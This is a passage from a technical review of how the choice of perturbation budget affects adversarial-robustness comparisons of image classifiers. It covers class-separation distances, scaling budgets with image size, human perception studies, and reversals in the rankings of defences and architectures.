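Comparing models at a matched accuracy instead of a fixed budget can change which one looks better. Schott and colleagues compared the adversarially trained MNIST model with their own model, Binary ABS, which learns what images of each digit look like and reduces pixels to black or white. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained model kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS kept 77%. But the median attack size needed to fool the model was larger for Binary ABS, at 0.44 compared with 0.34. The adversarially trained model had been trained against attacks of size 0.3, and Schott and colleagues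 point out that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS. They also concede that Binary ABS's structure blocks gradients, which may have given it an unfair advantage, so its median of 0.44 may be too high.

The measure depends on how strong the attack is. The same adversarially trained MNIST model was first reported to have an ℓ2 median above 5. Schott and colleagues reduced it to 1.4, and the boundary-walking attack of 2019 reduced it to 1.15. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that the median becomes infinite when an attack fails on more than half the images. The paper therefore takes the strongest attack for each image and reports both the median and the accuracy at a threshold.

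### Questions that do not need a ranking

Circularity doesn't matter when the researcher is measuring something other than which model is more robust. Studies of transfer, for example, test whether images that fool one model also fool another, so it helps to know that every image fools the first. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) attacked a standard digit classifier using the smallest ε that fooled it on each of 1,000 images, then tested the altered images on models trained with an extra class for pictures that are not digits. The standard classifier's accuracy on these images is zero by design, and the result is the number of errors the other models make.

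Adversarial images that barely fool the source model may understate how well attacks transfer to other models. In the momentum paper's experiments, images made to fool one ImageNet network fooled another at a rate that grew roughly in proportion to ε. A researcher comparing transfer from several source models could choose each model's ε so that the attacks all remove the same, larger amount of accuracy, but should then report the ε values, since larger perturbations transfer more easily whatever the source.

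A defence can also look more effective against a stronger attack, because there is more lost accuracy to recover. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time without an attack. A mild attack lowers this to 50%, and the defence raises it to 70%. A strong attack lowers it to 10%, and the defence raises it to 50%. The raw gain doubles from 20 to 40 points, but in both cases the defence recovers half of the loss.

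*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), which tests defences for robots that act on camera images, reports this recovered fraction for that reason. It also tunes the attack on the undefended system before testing any defence. Reporting the fraction is easier than matching the drop, but the fraction can change as ε grows, since many defences work against small perturbations and fail against large ones. Rematching the attack after adding the defence would cancel the recovery, so it would be a mistake if the aim is to measure that recovery.

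### What one matched point hides

A matched budget corresponds to one accuracy level on the robustness curve. The table gives the ε, in steps of 1/255, at which the accuracy of P and Q falls to each of several levels.

| Accuracy left | 80% | 71% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Model Q | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 12.0 |

At 80% accuracy, P withstands twice the perturbation that Q does, but at 30%, Q withstands 1.5 times as much as P. A reader who saw only the medians would conclude that Q is about 31% better and miss the reversal. P is the better choice for a system that becomes useless below 80% accuracy.

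Two real models had the same median but different accuracy under a slightly smaller attack. Schott and colleagues also tested an ordinary MNIST network that first turned each pixel black or white. Its ℓ∞ median was 0.34, the same as the adversarially trained model's. At 0.3, the ordinary network kept 64% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 88%, a 24-point gap that matching at 50% accuracy would have missed. The adversarially trained model's accuracy fell by about 38 points between 0.3 and 0.34.

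An extreme accuracy target makes the problem worse. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) compares its models with a baseline partly by the smallest distortion that brings accuracy to zero, which a single unusually resistant image can determine.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) measures the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where accuracy falls below the minimum for the system to be useful. With that threshold kept at 50%, P's area is 400 and Q's is about 488, in points of accuracy times steps of 1/255. Q's lead shrinks from 31% to 22% because P is more accurate at small budgets. The measure also needs no separate cap on ε. A ten-class classifier that always predicts "cat" scores zero because its accuracy never reaches 50%.

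Reporting the matching ε at several accuracies, such as 75%, 50% and 25%, would show more than reporting it at one. With enough levels, the table becomes the robustness curve with its axes swapped. A researcher who has computed the median with a minimum-norm attack can get the other levels from the same results.

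## The case for scaling the budget to the data and to human perception

An altered image counts as adversarial only if it still belongs to its original class, which depends on the images and on the people who label them. Matching attacks by the accuracy they remove ignores this, because it sets ε from the models' failures alone. Handwritten digits can stay recognizable after large changes in brightness because they are nearly black and white, while photographs of two different traffic signs may differ only slightly. On this view, whether a budget such as 8/255 is large or small depends on which images it applies to and whose judgement decides the correct label.

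### How far apart the classes are

Risse and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes, which they call the inter-class distance. They scaled all values to between 0 and 1 and removed duplicates and corrupted images. The table lists the smallest ℓ∞ distance they found in each dataset and half that distance.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half | Half, in 1/255 |
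|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98,139 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 43 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 9 |

Suppose two images of different classes differ by at most D in any pixel value. Their average differs from each by at most D/2, so an attacker with a budget of D/2 can turn either image into that average. The classifier gives the average one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals. No classifier can therefore be perfectly robust on the dataset once ε reaches half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

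Risse and colleagues place this threshold higher. They write that on CIFAR-10, it becomes possible to turn images of different classes into each other at 0.25 and above, and that any classifier must then trade accuracy against robustness. The trade-off begins at 0.135, when the two regions of allowed perturbations first touch, although an attacker does need about 0.25 to turn one image completely into the other. No classifier could withstand a budget of 0.2 on every CIFAR-10 image, even though that budget is below the published threshold.

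The correction doesn't change their main example. They consider an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 reasonable for MNIST and impossible for the traffic signs, which is true under either rule. The correction does affect Durgule's study of Fashion-MNIST, whose larger budget of 0.2 is below the full distance of 0.36 but above half of it, 0.18.

Crossing the threshold may lower robust accuracy only slightly. One close pair forces one mistake, which is 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 images. The forced loss in accuracy is large only if many images have close neighbours in other classes, so a researcher needs the whole distribution of distances to judge when a budget becomes unreasonable.

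### A second measurement of class separation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use the half-distance rule in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they prove that some classifier then labels every image correctly under any perturbation up to size r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. A perturbation of size r leaves the image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the label stays correct.

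They compared each training image with its closest training image of a different class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half | Half ÷ typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
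| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances are 16% and 21% smaller than those of Risse and colleagues, probably because the samples are larger. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, which gives about 25 times as many pairs as 10,000 images, and adding pairs can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. The smallest distance in the population could be smaller still.

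A minimum is also sensitive to errors in the data. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples, because one picture appears twice with different labels and another is very noisy. With the duplicate included, the smallest distance would be zero and no positive budget would pass the test. The distance that 99% of images exceed would be less sensitive to such errors.

Separation sets only an upper limit on the budget. The theorem assumes a classifier built from every image each class could contain, which no training set provides, and Yang and colleagues leave open how existing methods could train such a network. Their results show that the customary budgets don't rule out robustness on these datasets, but they give no reason to choose 8/255 over 4/255 on CIFAR-10, since both are far below the limit.

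### What a proportional budget would look like

A researcher could set the budget to the same fraction of the half-distance on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is 23% of the half-distance of 0.135. Using the distances of Risse and colleagues, the same fraction would give about 26/255 (0.10) for MNIST, 11/255 for Fashion-MNIST and 2/255 for the traffic signs. The MNIST value equals the smaller of the two customary ones.

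But the result depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the smallest distance is 3.03 for MNIST, 3.61 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the traffic signs. Scaling RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in the same way gives 0.42 for MNIST. MNIST's budget would therefore be more than three times CIFAR-10's under ℓ∞ but smaller than CIFAR-10's under ℓ2. Images of two different digits nearly always differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel, which makes the ℓ∞ distance large. The ℓ2 distance combines the differences across all values, and an MNIST image has only 784 values, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

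Whether a familiar budget is feasible can also depend on the norm. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is modest on CIFAR-10, but on the traffic signs it exceeds 0.45, half the smallest distance.

### How budgets grow with the number of pixels

Image size complicates the choice of budget even when the pictures show the same subject. Suppose an attacker changes every value of a colour image by 8/255, first at 32 × 32 pixels and then at 224 × 224, a common size for ImageNet classifiers.

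| | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 3,072 | 150,528 | 49 times |
| ℓ∞ size | 8/255 | 8/255 | none |
| ℓ2 size | 1.74 | 12.2 | 7 times |
| ℓ1 size | 96.4 | 4,722 | 49 times |

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, write this as a conversion rule:

ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p),

where d is the number of values in the image and p is the norm. The exponent is 1 for ℓ1, 1/2 for ℓ2 and 0 for ℓ∞. The rule keeps the average ratio between the size of the image and the size of the perturbation constant, so they suggest that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

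By this rule, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 at 32 × 32 becomes 3.5 at 224 × 224. Keeping 0.5 for the larger images would reduce the root-mean-square change per value from 2.3/255 to 0.33/255. Two papers that both state "ℓ2, ε = 0.5" may therefore describe very different attacks.

The measured class distances roughly follow the rule. Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the rule predicts equal ℓ∞ distances, doubled ℓ2 distances and fourfold ℓ1 distances. In the data of Risse and colleagues, the smallest ℓ∞ distances are equal, while the smallest ℓ2 distance in Tiny-ImageNet is 1.5 times that in CIFAR-10 and the smallest ℓ1 distance is 2.8 times. The Tiny-ImageNet sample is almost ten times larger than the CIFAR-10 sample, which may explain part of the shortfall.

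### Why larger images are easier to attack

The same change per pixel may look equally small to people at every image size but do more damage to a network that takes larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain this with a single artificial neuron that computes a weighted sum of d inputs. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the output changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Networks usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the output doesn't grow with d. The attack then changes the output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. This grows with d because the attacker's changes all push the output the same way, whereas random noise would mostly cancel out.

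Increasing the image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 raises √d from 55 to 388, so the same ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the output about seven times as far. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for fully connected and convolutional networks before training, for any ℓp norm, provided ε follows their conversion rule. They also show that layers which average neighbouring values reduce the effect. Their proof doesn't cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNets.

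According to the theory, the ℓ2 length of the gradient stays constant as images grow, so an unscaled ℓ2 budget should do about the same damage at every size. Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold constant. A budget of 0.5 at both sizes should test networks equally hard, while 0.5 for the smaller images and 3.5 for the larger ones gives people equally large changes per pixel.

To test the theory after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability grew with image size as predicted. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. The test attacks were only 0.08% of the pixel range,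 or about 0.2/255, so the experiment provides little evidence about budgets of 4/255 or 8/255.

Results were more encouraging with real high-resolution photographs. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better with the original 256 × 256 images than with shrunken copies. The added detail in the larger images helped once training had dealt with their greater vulnerability.

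### Whether the images or the networks are to blame

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, look for limits that apply to every classifier, however well someone trains it. Their theorem concerns classes spread through the space of all possible images. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly. If the classifier assigns the class less than half of the space, then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error with probability at least

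1 − U × exp(−πε²) ÷ (2πε).

(The printed theorem has a slip in the exponent. This is the corrected form from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.)

Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of ε = 1.74. At that ε, with U = 1, fewer than one image in 100,000 could be safe. If the change per pixel stays constant while images grow, ε grows too and the bound becomes stricter. But the bound depends heavily on U, which equals 1 only if images are evenly spread, and real images are far from evenly spread because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

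Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the ℓ2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. A classifier for the large images can average each block and classify the result as an ordinary digit, and the averaging shrinks any ℓ2 perturbation by at least a factor of b. The conversion rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives the same factor, since an image with b² times as many pixels gets b times the ℓ2 budget.

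Normally trained networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, however, the robustness curve doubled in width from the original digits to the 56 × 56 ones and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues therefore blame the training process for the extra vulnerability of normally trained networks on larger images.

They attribute differences in vulnerability between datasets to the complexity of the images. A 56 × 56 MNIST digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 network was far more vulnerable with or without adversarial training. If this is right, a budget adjusted only for the number of values per image would still be much too large for some datasets and too small for others.

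Two other papers limit how far such impossibility results apply to photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. People recognise photographs reliably, so natural images may well meet that condition. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates the limits on robustness from real data and finds that high-dimensional geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

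Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this packing on vegetable seeds, food photographs and AI-generated pictures. They drew a box around each class and estimated the rate λ at which its volume shrinks, as exp(−λn) for n values per image. The bound is informative about an attack that changes an image by a mean square of 0.0001 per value only if λ is below about 0.0003. The smallest estimate for any class was 0.66, and λ rose with resolution, from an average of 0.80 for the seeds at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The estimates are rough, since each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original images and the rest were altered copies. But the gap is so large that the theorem almost certainly can't explain why attacks succeed on these images.

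Attacks nevertheless got easier as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the three datasets at four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and measured the smallest mean squared change that let 90% of attacks succeed. It generally shrank as resolution rose, for both standard and defended networks. Mean squared change already accounts for the number of pixels, so scaling an ℓ2 budget by √d would not have made the attacks equally hard at every size.

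Their adversarial training may have been mild, because it stopped altering each image as soon as the network misclassified it. That could be why the dependence on size persisted here but disappeared under strong training in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the networks.

The most robust model also changed with image resolution, which a study at a single image size would have missed. When the task was to identify which generator had produced an image, an adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust at 64 and 128 pixels, and an adversarially trained EfficientNet was at 256. At 400 pixels, the most robust was a CLIP-based model that applies JPEG compression to its input.

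### What people can still recognise

Distances between images in a dataset are a poor substitute for human judgement, because the nearest image that people would label differently may not be in the dataset. For example, if a handwritten 4 has an open top and white strokes on black, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can brighten the gap from 0 to 0.4 and dim the strokes from 1 to 0.6. The gap then looks like a fainter stroke, and many people would read the digit as a 9, even though the budget is below MNIST's half-distance of 0.44.

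Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens with real models in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They reversed the usual attack by searching for small perturbations that change the digit people see but not the model's answer. Some of their MNIST perturbations changed the label that human raters gave, despite being within a budget at which the model was provably robust. The usual robustness test counted the model's unchanged answer as a success, although it no longer matched the digit people saw. With a budget that large, higher robust accuracy can mean worse agreement with people.

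CIFAR-10 has the same problem at a much smaller budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human evaluation in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using attacked images that had fooled their best model, the current leader on RobustBench's 8/255 list. They estimate that human accuracy under this attack also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

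Measured against the 90% human figure, the leader's 73.71% is about 16 points short, rather than 26 points short of a perfect score. The result also shows that class separation is a poor guide to human perception, since 8/255 is less than a quarter of CIFAR-10's half-distance. The study was small, so the 90% figure is uncertain, but it is better evidence about labels than a distance between pairs of images.

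Bouniot and colleagues chose the two upper limits for their average, 16/255 and 30/255, by eye and illustrate them with CIFAR-10 images. They acknowledge that the limit may depend on the dataset but use the same two values for CIFAR-100, where people would have to tell apart many similar classes.

Their upper value is close to the half-distances for CIFAR-10, which are 27/255 and 34/255 in the two measurements. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because one value is the perturbation size at which people can no longer recognize the class, and the other is the size at which two particular photographs could be changed into the same image. Both limits are far above 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues already found altered labels.

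### When people and ℓp norms disagree

A single ε allows all changes of the same size, but people notice some far more than others. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a network classifies as a traffic light after an ℓ∞ attack, which visibly distorts the smooth sky. An attack that changes only a few pixels can hide its changes in the grass, where the picture is already busy. Large changes can also go unnoticed, as when a finely striped picture is shifted sideways by one pixel and many values change from black to white.

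One remedy would be to measure perturbations with a formula that imitates human judgement. The popular LPIPS metric compares how a neural network responds to two images, with weights tuned to match people's choices about which of two altered pictures looks closer to an original. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, tested whether LPIPS could put ℓ∞ attacks on a common scale with Wasserstein attacks, which can move only a limited amount of brightness a limited distance across the picture.

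The researchers attacked a VGG network on ten ImageNet classes, then added the perturbations made for some images to other images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attacked images fooled the network 99% of the time, while the images with swapped perturbations fooled it 7.2% of the time. Because the changes look similar, a measure of human perception should give the two groups similar scores.

LPIPS gave the attacked images clearly higher scores when it used the same kind of network as the one under attack. With two other networks, the difference nearly vanished for the ℓ∞ attack but remained for the Wasserstein attacks, even though the researchers had chosen ε for those attacks to match the ℓ∞ attack's success rate. An attack can therefore fool LPIPS as well as the classifier, and appliedAI concludes that human surveys are still necessary. According to the article, the swapped perturbations may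 be slightly easier to see than the originals, so some of the difference could be real.

### Medical images and sensor data

For medical images, it is unclear whose judgement should count, since most people can't label a tissue sample or an ultrasound scan. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks rely on patterns that predict the diagnosis but that tiny perturbations can reverse. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on five medical datasets, with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They perturbed each training image so that a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, gave it that wrong label, and trained a new network on the result. The new network reached 59.24% accuracy on unperturbed tissue images, against 11% for guessing, so such patterns do carry information.

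The budget determines which patterns count as fragile, so Mouton and colleagues repeated their experiments at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on clean images, and networks trained on the mislabelled images got slightly better on some datasets and clearly worse on others. The main conclusions held at both budgets. But this check compares accuracy on clean images, so it can't show which budget would better separate robust medical classifiers from fragile ones. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to almost zero and left the adversarially trained networks with 57% to 74% accuracy.

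Mouton and colleagues expect the attacked images to look unchanged to a trained radiologist. This is plausible at 4/255, but they did not measure it, and a small change in texture could matter more in a scan than in a photograph of a lorry. A study equivalent to the human one on CIFAR-10 would have a panel of specialists label attacked images.

Risse and colleagues also measured a dataset in which 561 numbers derived from smartphone sensors describe one of six activities, such as walking. Nobody, not even a specialist, can look at such a list and tell whether it still describes walking after a change of 0.1. The distance between classes can still be measured. Its smallest ℓ∞ value among 2,947 samples is 0.26, so perfect robustness is impossible at budgets of 0.13 or more. Below that limit, a budget would have to be based on knowledge of the sensors, for example how much their readings vary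 when the same person repeats the same movement.

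## Whether rankings of architectures and defences change with the budget

If the same models came first at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, it would hardly matter which budget researchers agreed on, as long as it avoided ceiling and floor effects. The theorem on crossing curves shows that rankings can change any number of times on artificial data, but how often and by how much they change for trained networks has to be measured.

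### Near ties and real reversals

A small change in score can move a model several places in a ranking. If six models score between 64% and 67%, losing three points can move the best of them from first to sixth. A reversal between two models matters only if one clearly leads at one budget and the other clearly leads at another.

The lead needed to rank two models reliably depends on the number of test images. If exactly one of the two models withstands the attack on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about √(0.10 ÷ n) for n images, which is 1 point for 1,000 images and 0.3 points for 10,000. A lead of less than about two points on 1,000 images could easily vanish on a different set.

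### Five training methods on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues compared five small networks that had the same architecture, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but were trained differently. One had ordinary training and another had adversarial training. A third was trained to minimise a guaranteed upper bound on the loss within the budget, which makes it a provable defence. The last two used margin regularisation, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. One combined this with adversarial training, and the other used a universal version that covers several norms at once.

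The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under an ℓ∞ PGD attack.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Provable defence | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margins with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Universal margins | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255, five points ahead of the provable defence, but trails it by 11 points at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. With 10,000 images, all three gaps are too large to count as near ties. By linear interpolation, the two defences would be equal just below 2/255. Of the three customary CIFAR-10 budgets, 2/255 would therefore give a near tie, and 4/255 and 8/255 would favour the provable defence.

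The order changes again at 8/255, where adversarial training drops from third to fourth, behind universal margins. This change means very little, because the two scores are 8% and 9%, both below the 10% expected from guessing.

The networks are tiny by current standards, and each method is represented by a single network. Some were also tested on much larger perturbations than they were trained on. For a CIFAR-10 network that combines margins with adversarial training, Risse and colleagues give a training budget of 2/255, a quarter of the largest test budget. The table is good evidence that different kinds of training produce curves of different steepness, but weaker evidence about modern defences that all train for 8/255.

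Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking. Risse and colleagues compared the universal-margin network with one trained for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.1. The ℓ2-trained network was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, while the universal-margin network was more robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Both budgets are typical in the literature.

### Thirty defences at ten budgets

Scionis and colleagues measured the largest set of rank changes, running AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets each, with 1,000 test images per dataset. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking across budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places.

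Nine of the ten budgets are percentiles of the breaking points that their own attacks found, and the tenth is the benchmark's usual budget. If the percentiles are evenly spaced, they run from a budget that breaks about a tenth of the images to one that breaks about nine tenths. At the low end, the models must rank in nearly the same order as they do on clean accuracy, and at the high end most have little accuracy left to compare. Some of the changes in ranking therefore probably come from budgets that nobody would choose for a benchmark.

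Counting how many places a model moves in the ranking also ignores the size of the accuracy gaps. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, three of the CIFAR-10 models keep 7.4% accuracy or less, and the other 17 fall between 58.4% and 77.1%. Six of these lie between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a difference of about three points can move a model five places.

Each model's reported accuracy at the usual budget and its Defense Optimality Index, which orders models by average breaking point, can help to separate near ties from real reversals. If model A is more accurate than model B at the usual budget but has a smaller average breaking point, their accuracy curves must cross at some budget (leaving aside small differences between the attacks behind the two results). The table counts such pairs and gives the largest accuracy gap among them at the usual budget.

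| Models and norm | Usual budget | Pairs of models | Pairs in opposite order | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 190 | 3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 190 | 31 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 45 | 4 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 45 | 1 | 0.4 |

In three of the four rows, a single budget gave nearly the same ranking as the whole curve, and the exceptions were close to ties. For some pairs, any budget gives the same order. For example, Scionis and colleagues show that the ℓ∞ curve of one CIFAR-10 model, C9, lies below that of another, C6, at every perturbation size, with a gap of 31 points at 8/255.

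On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, by contrast, some rankings really do reverse as the budget grows. Accuracy at 0.5 and average breaking point put 31 pairs of models in opposite order. In 20 of these pairs, the model that overtakes its rival is either C8, trained against ℓ1 attacks, or C9, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At 0.5, C8 is 14th with 62.2% accuracy and C19, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, is fourth with 71.1%, but C8's average breaking point is 24% larger than C19's. C9 trails C19 by 12.2 points at 0.5, but the two models' curves cross at a larger budget in a plot by Scionis and colleagues. A leaderboard at 0.5 would not show these reversals.

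Four of the CIFAR-10 models were trained only against ℓ2 attacks, the type used in this test. Only one pair of these models changes order between budgets, and the two are 0.1 points apart at a budget of 0.5. Models trained against the same threat seem to have robustness curves of similar shape, which supports RobustBench's practice of giving ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models separate leaderboards.

The count is a minimum, because two curves can cross even when the same model does better in both results. On ImageNet, model I3 leads I1 by 8.7 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and has a slightly larger average breaking point, but I1 overtakes it at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues report no other ℓ∞ pair that changes order past the usual budget.

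### Defences tuned to one budget

A defence can look better at a particular budget because its designers trained it for that budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues found that the curves of networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 changed slope near that budget, which they took as a possible sign of this. They point out that plotting the whole curve can't stop researchers from tuning a defence to one threshold, but can reveal it.

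Rankings can change with the budget. In tests by Schott and colleagues, an adversarially trained MNIST model led Binary ABS by 11 points at its training budget of 0.3 but trailed it at 0.34, unless blocked gradients inflated Binary ABS's score.

Training a network at the test budget doesn't always reverse a ranking. Durgule's network trained at 0.1 did worse than the one trained at 0.2 even at a test budget of 0.1, where its training should have helped it most.

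Tuning should matter most when the models being compared were trained for different budgets or in different ways. If every model was trained for 8/255, testing at 8/255 probably raises all their scores by similar amounts, which may be why so few pairs changed order under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. C6 might be an exception. It trails C4 by 1.3 points at 8/255, but its average breaking point is about 5% larger. C4 may fit the benchmark's budget slightly better, although the gap could also be due to chance, since the test used only 1,000 images.

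Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, extend the argument to the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A normally trained model is usually the most accurate at ε = 0 and the least accurate at customary budgets, while an adversarially trained model shows the reverse pattern. The researchers suggest that the two are most robust at different budgets. They call conclusions from a single ε misleading and prefer to measure the smallest ε at which each image is misclassified.

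How much the choice of budget matters depends on where the accuracy curves cross. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet with one trained adversarially. The normal network has 76.9% clean accuracy but 17.8% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. The adversarially trained network has 66.77% clean accuracy and 26.41% at 4/255, so it must have at least 26.41% at 0.001. The curves therefore cross below 0.001, and the adversarially trained network ranks higher at every customary ImageNet budget, so testing at one of these budgets is enough to tell an adversarially trained network from a normally trained one.

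### 6,466 architectures with the same training

Ideally, a researcher comparing architectures would train many of them in the same way and attack each one at many budgets. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) did this in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* for a whole search space, a fixed set of network designs that algorithms search for good ones. Every network in it repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average over neighbouring values or nothing at all. This gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

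The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet with 120 classes, without adversarial training. Jung and colleagues attacked all 19,398 with four ℓ∞ attacks: FGSM, PGD, APGD (the adaptive version of PGD that AutoAttack runs first) and Square Attack. They ran each attack at perturbation budgets of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, in units of 1/255.

They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings of architectures agreed more across budgets of the same attack than across different attacks. For the defences of Scionis and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the correlation between accuracy at the usual budget and the average breaking point is about 0.94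 under ℓ∞ and 0.67 under ℓ2.

The choice of attack can have a large effect, as a search for robust architectures shows. Jung and colleagues used several algorithms to search for the network with the highest accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, then attacked the selected networks with all four methods at the same budget. The table gives the average result for the most successful algorithm on CIFAR-10, alongside the best score any architecture reaches against each attack.

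| Attack at 1/255 | Best of all architectures | Found by searching with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.24 | 69.10 |
| PGD | 58.85 | 48.27 |
| APGD | 54.02 | 23.18 |
| Square Attack | 73.61 | 69.47 |

The search found an architecture that is nearly the best against FGSM, a one-step attack, but its accuracy under APGD is 31 points below the best. Agreeing on a magnitude of 1/255 would therefore not have settled which architecture was most robust.

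The agreement across budgets is not very reassuring, because these networks had no defence. In experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, AutoAttack at 2/255 changed 94% of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's predictions. Most of the 6,466 networks therefore probably have close to zero accuracy under APGD at 4/255 and 8/255, which would make their rankings at those budgets largely noise.

Jung and colleagues also found a sign that the order changes with ε. They measured how strongly each network's outputs respond to a tiny change in the image, which should predict its behaviour under small attacks. Ranking the networks by this sensitivity agreed well with the measured order under FGSM and at small budgets of the other attacks, but the agreement disappeared at larger budgets, especially under APGD. If the order had stayed the same as the budget grew, the agreement would probably have persisted.

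Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, found a steadier pattern in the same data. They tested 15 quick predictors of accuracy, most of which need no training of the network, and report that the predictors' correlation with accuracy stays steady across budgets of one attack. But they plot the absolute value of the correlation, so a predictor that correlated at +0.3 with accuracy at a small budget and −0.3 at a large one would also look steady. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a reversal.

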